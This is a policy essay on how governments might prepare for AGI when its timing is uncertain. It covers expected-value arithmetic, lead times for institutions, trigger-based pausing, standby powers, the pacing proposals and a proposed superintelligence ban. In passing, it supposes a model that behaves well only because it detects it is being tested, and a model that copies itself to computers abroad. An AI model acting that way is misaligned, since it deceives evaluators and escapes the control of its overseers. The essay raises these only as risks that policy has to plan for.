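Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing a £100 billion loss, and that preparation would avert 5% of the loss. The most a government should pay for the preparation is then:

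10% × £100 billion × 5% = £500 million

If the chance is only 1%, the limit falls to £50 million. If AISI's work alone averted that 5%, its £360 million over four years would be worth paying at any probability above 7.2%. A minister can therefore think a disaster is very unlikely and still have good reason to fund a testing institute.

The 5% of the loss that preparation would avert matters as much as the 10% probability, although people argue much more about the probability. If preparation averted only 0.5% of the loss, a 10% chance would justify spending just £50 million. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that a forecast giving an event a 20% chance does not show a minister whether any policy would change that chance.

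The sum also treats every loss as money that a country can earn back. Britain would recover from a £100 billion loss, which is about a quarter of what its Covid-19 measures cost, but it might never recover from losing control of AI. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £10 trillion loss, with preparation again averting 5%, doubles the justified spending to £1 billion. But nobody can estimate such a small probability well, and the justified budget grows without limit as the imagined loss grows. A finance ministry could reasonably use the sum to rank ordinary precautions, and separately ask ministers how much risk of permanent loss they will accept.

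The sum also leaves out the harm that some policies do. A licensing scheme might avert £500 million of expected loss and cost £50 million to run, but delay medical products worth £1 billion. The country would be £550 million worse off on average. The delay would also be certain, while the benefit would depend on the danger being real. A rule could even increase the danger by driving research to a country with weaker oversight.

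Waiting can be valuable too. Suppose the full programme costs £400 million, so that buying it today brings an expected net gain of £100 million. The government could instead spend £40 million now on plans and a core staff, and the remaining £360 million only if a reliable warning sign appears in two years' time. If 8 of the 10 percentage points of risk fall after that date, the expected net gain is:

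(8% × £5 billion) − £40 million − (8% × £360 million) ≈ £331 million

Here £5 billion is the loss that preparation averts. Buying in stages leaves the country unprotected for two years, but it is worth three times as much as buying the whole programme at once, because the government will probably never have to spend most of the money. If fewer than about 3 of the 10 points fall after the sign, the government should buy everything at once. The example assumes a reliable sign and a programme that works as soon as the government pays for it. AISI's directors doubt that a clear sign would precede a sharp acceleration, and few real programmes start working immediately.

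### How long preparation takes

The table shows how long recent preparations took, or are scheduled to take, and when a similar effort would be ready if a government began it in December 2026.

| Preparation | Example | Time | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' internal safety standards | White House Accord | 4 months, if the companies meet their deadline | April 2027 |
| Formal review | Proposed EU report on AGI | 6 months | June 2027 |
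| Binding rules, made quickly | China's rules on generative AI, counted from ChatGPT's release | Under 9 months | By September 2027 |
| Public supercomputer | Isambard-AI in Bristol | About 2 years | Late 2028 |
| Testing body with over 100 technical staff | AISI | About 3 years | Late 2029 |
| Newly trained specialist | British doctorate | 3 to 4 years | Around 2030 |
| Binding rules with power to fine | EU AI Act | 5 years and 4 months | April 2032 |

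The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless companies slow down. If that forecast is right, only the first three preparations could be ready in time, and few democracies can make binding rules as quickly as China did. If AGI arrives in the mid-2030s, governments have time for all seven, provided they start within the next few years. The expert panel's longer forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Even on that forecast, a government would have to begin a law as slow as the AI Act by about 2033 to keep the chance that AGI arrives first to about 20%.

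In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The EU took longer than that to get from proposing the AI Act to being able to fine a frontier developer.

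Sarma and colleagues accept that, on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend "may not mature in time". They conclude that governments should begin immediately and put the quickest measures first. But a government that takes only quick measures will be poorly prepared if AGI is fifteen years away.

Lead times also complicate their advice on jobs. They think a government can wait for signs of displacement before it pays for more retraining or higher unemployment benefits. But it would need years of legislation and administrative work to be able to pay for them quickly, so that work can't wait.

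A new body can also exist for years before it is large enough to do its job. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If five companies each released six models a year, and a team of ten needed six weeks to test each one, CAISI would need about 35 testers to keep up. With 20, it would finish about 17 of the 30 tests, and companies could lawfully release the other 13 models untested.

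### Measures that help on any timeline

A government can start with measures it would want whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical experts, testing laboratories, systems for tracking AI's progress and forums where countries can coordinate. None of these depends on a particular kind of AI, so they should stay useful if companies change their methods. Better security for model weights is also useful on either timeline, because it protects a company's trade secrets today and could keep thieves from taking a much more dangerous model later. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's policy framework of the same name as Amodei's essay, calls for developers to protect their whole development environment against both outsiders and their own staff.

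Existing institutions are also easier to redirect than new ones are to create, as the journalist Ezra Klein argued to Robert Wiblin in a 2023 interview, *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI*. A public research programme with a different purpose could turn to safety in an emergency because it would already have staff and laboratories. But Klein thought a sudden leap in AI's abilities would leave policy so far behind that people could do little but hope.

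The main objection is that governments agree on these measures because they restrict nobody. A company could ignore even excellent government testers. A government that wants its testers to make a difference must eventually decide what happens when a model fails their tests, which is the part companies will resist.

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to support AI research, infrastructure and talent continuously, whatever their timelines. That is harder to defend, because the case for it, unlike the case for supporting testing, depends on how dangerous officials think AI is. Officials who believed that superintelligence was two years away and that nobody could control it would have good reason to stop subsidising faster progress, though they might continue if they feared a rival more.

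### Rules with a trigger

A trigger-based rule is one that governments or companies agree now but that takes effect only when someone observes a stated capability or event. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed an early version for AI developers:

1. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some research and development.
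3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. They analyse the danger and put precautions in place.
5. They resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Such a rule can appeal to people who disagree about timelines. A sceptic who sees only a 1% chance that a model will ever fail should expect to bear about 1% of the cost of a pause, plus the cost of testing. Someone who expects a failure next year gets a commitment that companies would be much less willing to make once they had a valuable model to protect.

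Choosing the trigger is difficult. Sarma and colleagues list several signs that should make governments reassess their plans, but advise against tying a fixed response to any of them. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events. One of their signs is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, but people could argue for months about whether that counts as automating half of the research.

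Imperfect tests are another reason for caution. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags about 5% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 50, so only 15% of its alarms would be right. A rule that stopped development after every alarm would usually stop a safe model. If the first alarm instead led to a second, independent test that was equally accurate, about 77% of the models flagged by both would be dangerous, though the second test would probably clear one dangerous model by mistake. The first alarm should therefore start an investigation, and only the second should stop work. This assumes that a model does not behave well merely because it detects a test.

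Security rules also need an early trigger, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU might speed up its decisions when models can work independently on month-long tasks, when many people lose their jobs, or when someone credibly demonstrates a catastrophic misuse. Widespread job losses would come too late to help control a dangerous model.

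### Powers and drafts kept in reserve

A standby power is a legal power that ministers already hold but do not use until they need it. An easier alternative is to draft a law and keep it ready for Parliament, as British officials did for an influenza pandemic.

Klein told Wiblin that experts should keep such proposals "on the shelf, not in your drawer", so that legislators can find them and already trust the people who wrote them. He expected AI regulation to follow an accident, such as a huge online fraud or the failure of critical infrastructure. The week after the accident would be the worst time to start drafting, because ministers would want an answer and companies would have the most lawyers available.

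A draft bill costs so little that it is worth preparing on almost any forecast. If it costs £1 million and would avert 0.1% of a £100 billion loss, it breaks even when the chance of that loss is 1%. The main risk is that officials draft for the wrong emergency, as British planners did with influenza. A bill about AI-assisted cyberattacks might be of little use against a model that copies itself to computers abroad.

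American officials have already shown that they can use an existing power quickly, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and restricted access to it after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. But export law is poorly suited to this purpose, because the greatest danger may come from a model that a company uses only in its own American laboratory to build the next one.

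Standing powers can also be abused. A president or minister who can stop a company's work might use the power against a political opponent, or threaten to use it to extract favours. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring an independent body to confirm the danger, and by making each order expire after a few weeks unless legislators renew it. Such safeguards take time to design, which is a good reason to write the law before an emergency.

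### A review before the big decisions

Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report" and receive it within six months. An eminent and technically credible author would lead a small team, with enough independence to reach unwelcome conclusions and enough money to compete with AI companies for staff. The report would set out who should do what and by when. It would also include a contingency plan in case AGI arrived very quickly, and ways to avoid wasting money if it did not.

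They give three reasons for starting with a report. Europe might spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and then find that the technology had changed, and it may get only a few chances to decide correctly. AGI would affect defence, welfare, trade and energy at once, so separate ministries could easily work against each other. Technical details can also change which policies make sense.

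Negele and colleagues take Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness as their model, but its record is also the best argument against them. A year after publication, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations, or about 11%. They reply that the report still changed how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness, and made inaction harder to defend. That may be enough for a slow economic problem, but if short timelines are right, a report on AGI that improved the debate and led to only 11% of the necessary action would be a failure.

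A review is most useful for expensive and hard-to-reverse choices, such as how many data centres to build and whether to seek a treaty. It is a poor reason to delay hiring testers or securing model weights, since any sensible report would recommend both. The expert commission that Lord Tarassenko proposed for Britain could work on the same terms. If either review started in January 2027, it would finish by July, in time to inform the G20 summit in November.

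### Slowing the frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by employees of frontier AI labs in July 2026, warns that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not ask companies to slow down immediately. The tools might include ways for rivals to check how much computing power each is using, and for what. Fortune called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract signatures but leaves governments to work out what to build.

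The letter also explains why companies do not slow down on their own. Each company gains customers and investment by going faster, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement between companies to slow down might also break competition law. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the companies wanted, but the AI bill due for a vote in mid-September concerned who pays for power connections.

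That month Dario Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). David Sacks, Trump's adviser, replied that the companies were the frontier and should slow down without asking anyone's permission. Sacks overlooked the prisoner's dilemma, because if Anthropic slowed down alone, its competitors would overtake it.

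On 30 November Amodei published more detailed proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would assess the risks of their models and submit to outside tests and audits, and evaluators would work inside the companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these evaluators as having employee-like access. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

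The waiting period is the most original proposal, because it has the greatest effect when progress is fastest. If a company needs six months to build each generation of models, a three-month wait reduces its pace by a third, from two generations a year to 1.3. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the same wait reduces the pace by three quarters, from twelve generations a year to three. A sceptic who thinks that AI will never do much of the research would lose little by agreeing. But the rule needs a good definition of "much stronger", since a company could otherwise avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

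Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026), which is when companies get a government to write rules that suit them, often by imposing costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. In October he had objected more specifically to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and he warned that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The EU also uses the 10²⁵ threshold.

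Amodei had already written in September that Anthropic argued for regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. That answers only a charge of bad faith, since a company can sincerely support rules that also help it. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic, but those two companies are also established and might benefit in the same way.

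A better reply is to consider which companies each proposal would burden most. An audit that costs $10 million takes 10% of a start-up's $100 million budget but only 0.1% of a $10 billion one, so Sacks has a strong case against audits with a low threshold. The waiting period mainly delays the companies with the best models and gives others time to catch up, so a market leader trying to keep competitors out would be unlikely to want it. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Legislators could raise the threshold and see whether he then supports those ideas.

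Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set its pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. His objection favors government evaluators over voluntary standards, so it supports part of Amodei's plan.

The plan's immediate prospects are poor. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and the Republican speaker of the House opposed a moratorium in September. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute expects the new Congress to want heavy regulation but notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. He sees that as a chance for a lighter law.

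### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that companies could build it safely. More than 50,000 people soon signed it, according to AI Safety Newsletter. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill for a ban. That month, Britain's government refused to support a similar bill.

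The case for banning superintelligence does not depend on when it might arrive. If nobody knows how to control it and people might never recover from a failure, developers should not build it, whether it is two years away or thirty. In principle, a ban would leave existing AI alone, so society could keep most of AI's current benefits. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) that governments should not wait for another warning shot. On this view, a rule that takes effect only after a specified event is too risky because that event may be the disaster.

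The first objection to a ban is that it would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could confirm that a system was superintelligent only after someone had built it, so a ban would have to stop weaker systems that might lead to it, and governments would have to monitor the computers that could train them. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the American bill would bring comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. R Street generally favours free markets and would dislike much milder rules too, but supporters of a ban still have to say how far below superintelligence it would start. A limit far above current models would restrict little today but might leave no margin for error, while a limit just above them would block safe systems that might have produced medicines and scientific discoveries.

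A ban in one country would also do little if others continued. The United States could restrict most of the leading companies, but it would want proof that China had stopped too. The tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for would therefore help supporters of a ban as well as those who only want a slower pace. The two groups disagree mainly about whether safety research can catch up while companies continue to improve their models. A waiting period may be enough if it can, but otherwise waiting 90 days between generations only postpones the danger.

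### If nobody knows what to do

When Ben Buchanan's interview prompted calls for governments to take AGI seriously, some readers asked what that would mean in practice. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* raises the same objection, and is largely correct about the central technical problem of control, which governments cannot solve by passing a law.

A government that cannot know how soon transformative AI will arrive can still hire testers, protect model weights, rehearse for an emergency and pay for research. Klein thought it could also slow companies down by requiring them to explain how their models reach decisions before selling them for certain uses. Companies that couldn't yet do this would have to wait. He expected voters to accept a demand for a better product more readily than a call to stop AI development because it might kill everyone.

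*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts that it is sometimes sensible to leave the hardest questions to future AI systems, which may be better at answering them. But it argues that some problems will arise before such help is available, and that some chances to act will close early. For example, a small group might use advanced AI to seize power before anyone had an AI adviser good enough to prevent it. Governments would do better to decide in advance who may command such systems, which is a constitutional question as well as a technical one.

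A government that acts before it knows how soon transformative AI will arrive risks making a bad rule that lasts. For example, a rule written in 2023 might cover only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. As computing becomes cheaper, that threshold covers more small companies, which is Sacks's complaint. It can also miss dangerous models from frontier companies, because developers now improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. Negele and colleagues point out that this shift could change the logic of AI policy.

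Legislators can limit this risk by writing the aim into law and leaving the numbers to a regulator. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's threshold without new legislation. Legislators can also make a rule expire unless they renew it. Both methods require officials who understand the technology well enough to update the rules, so a government that hires experts early needs less certainty before it legislates.

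### Which options need a belief in short timelines?

| Option | Does it depend on a short timeline? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, monitoring and security for model weights | No | They help with current models |
| Draft laws and emergency plans | No | They are worth their cost even at a 1% chance |
| Preparedness review | Hardly | It is cheap, but a six-month deadline makes sense only if AGI might come soon |
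| Trigger-based rules | No, if agreed now | They impose most of their cost only after the trigger |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Partly | It costs more the faster AI improves |
| Ban on superintelligence | Not in principle, but in practice yes | Governments would have to restrict weaker systems and monitor computing at once |
| Emergency hiring and immediate limits on training | Yes | They are expensive and disruptive if AGI is decades away |

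Officials who expect AGI in 2050 and colleagues who expect it in 2028 could agree today on the measures in the first four rows. They would still disagree about how quickly to carry them out and how much to spend to move faster.

Doing nothing also depends on a timeline. Sarma and colleagues class a wait-and-see approach to jobs as a policy that assumes AGI is far away, because a country can adjust only if workers lose their jobs gradually. A finance ministry that leaves its benefits system unchanged until unemployment rises makes the same assumption, even if nobody there has discussed when AGI might arrive.
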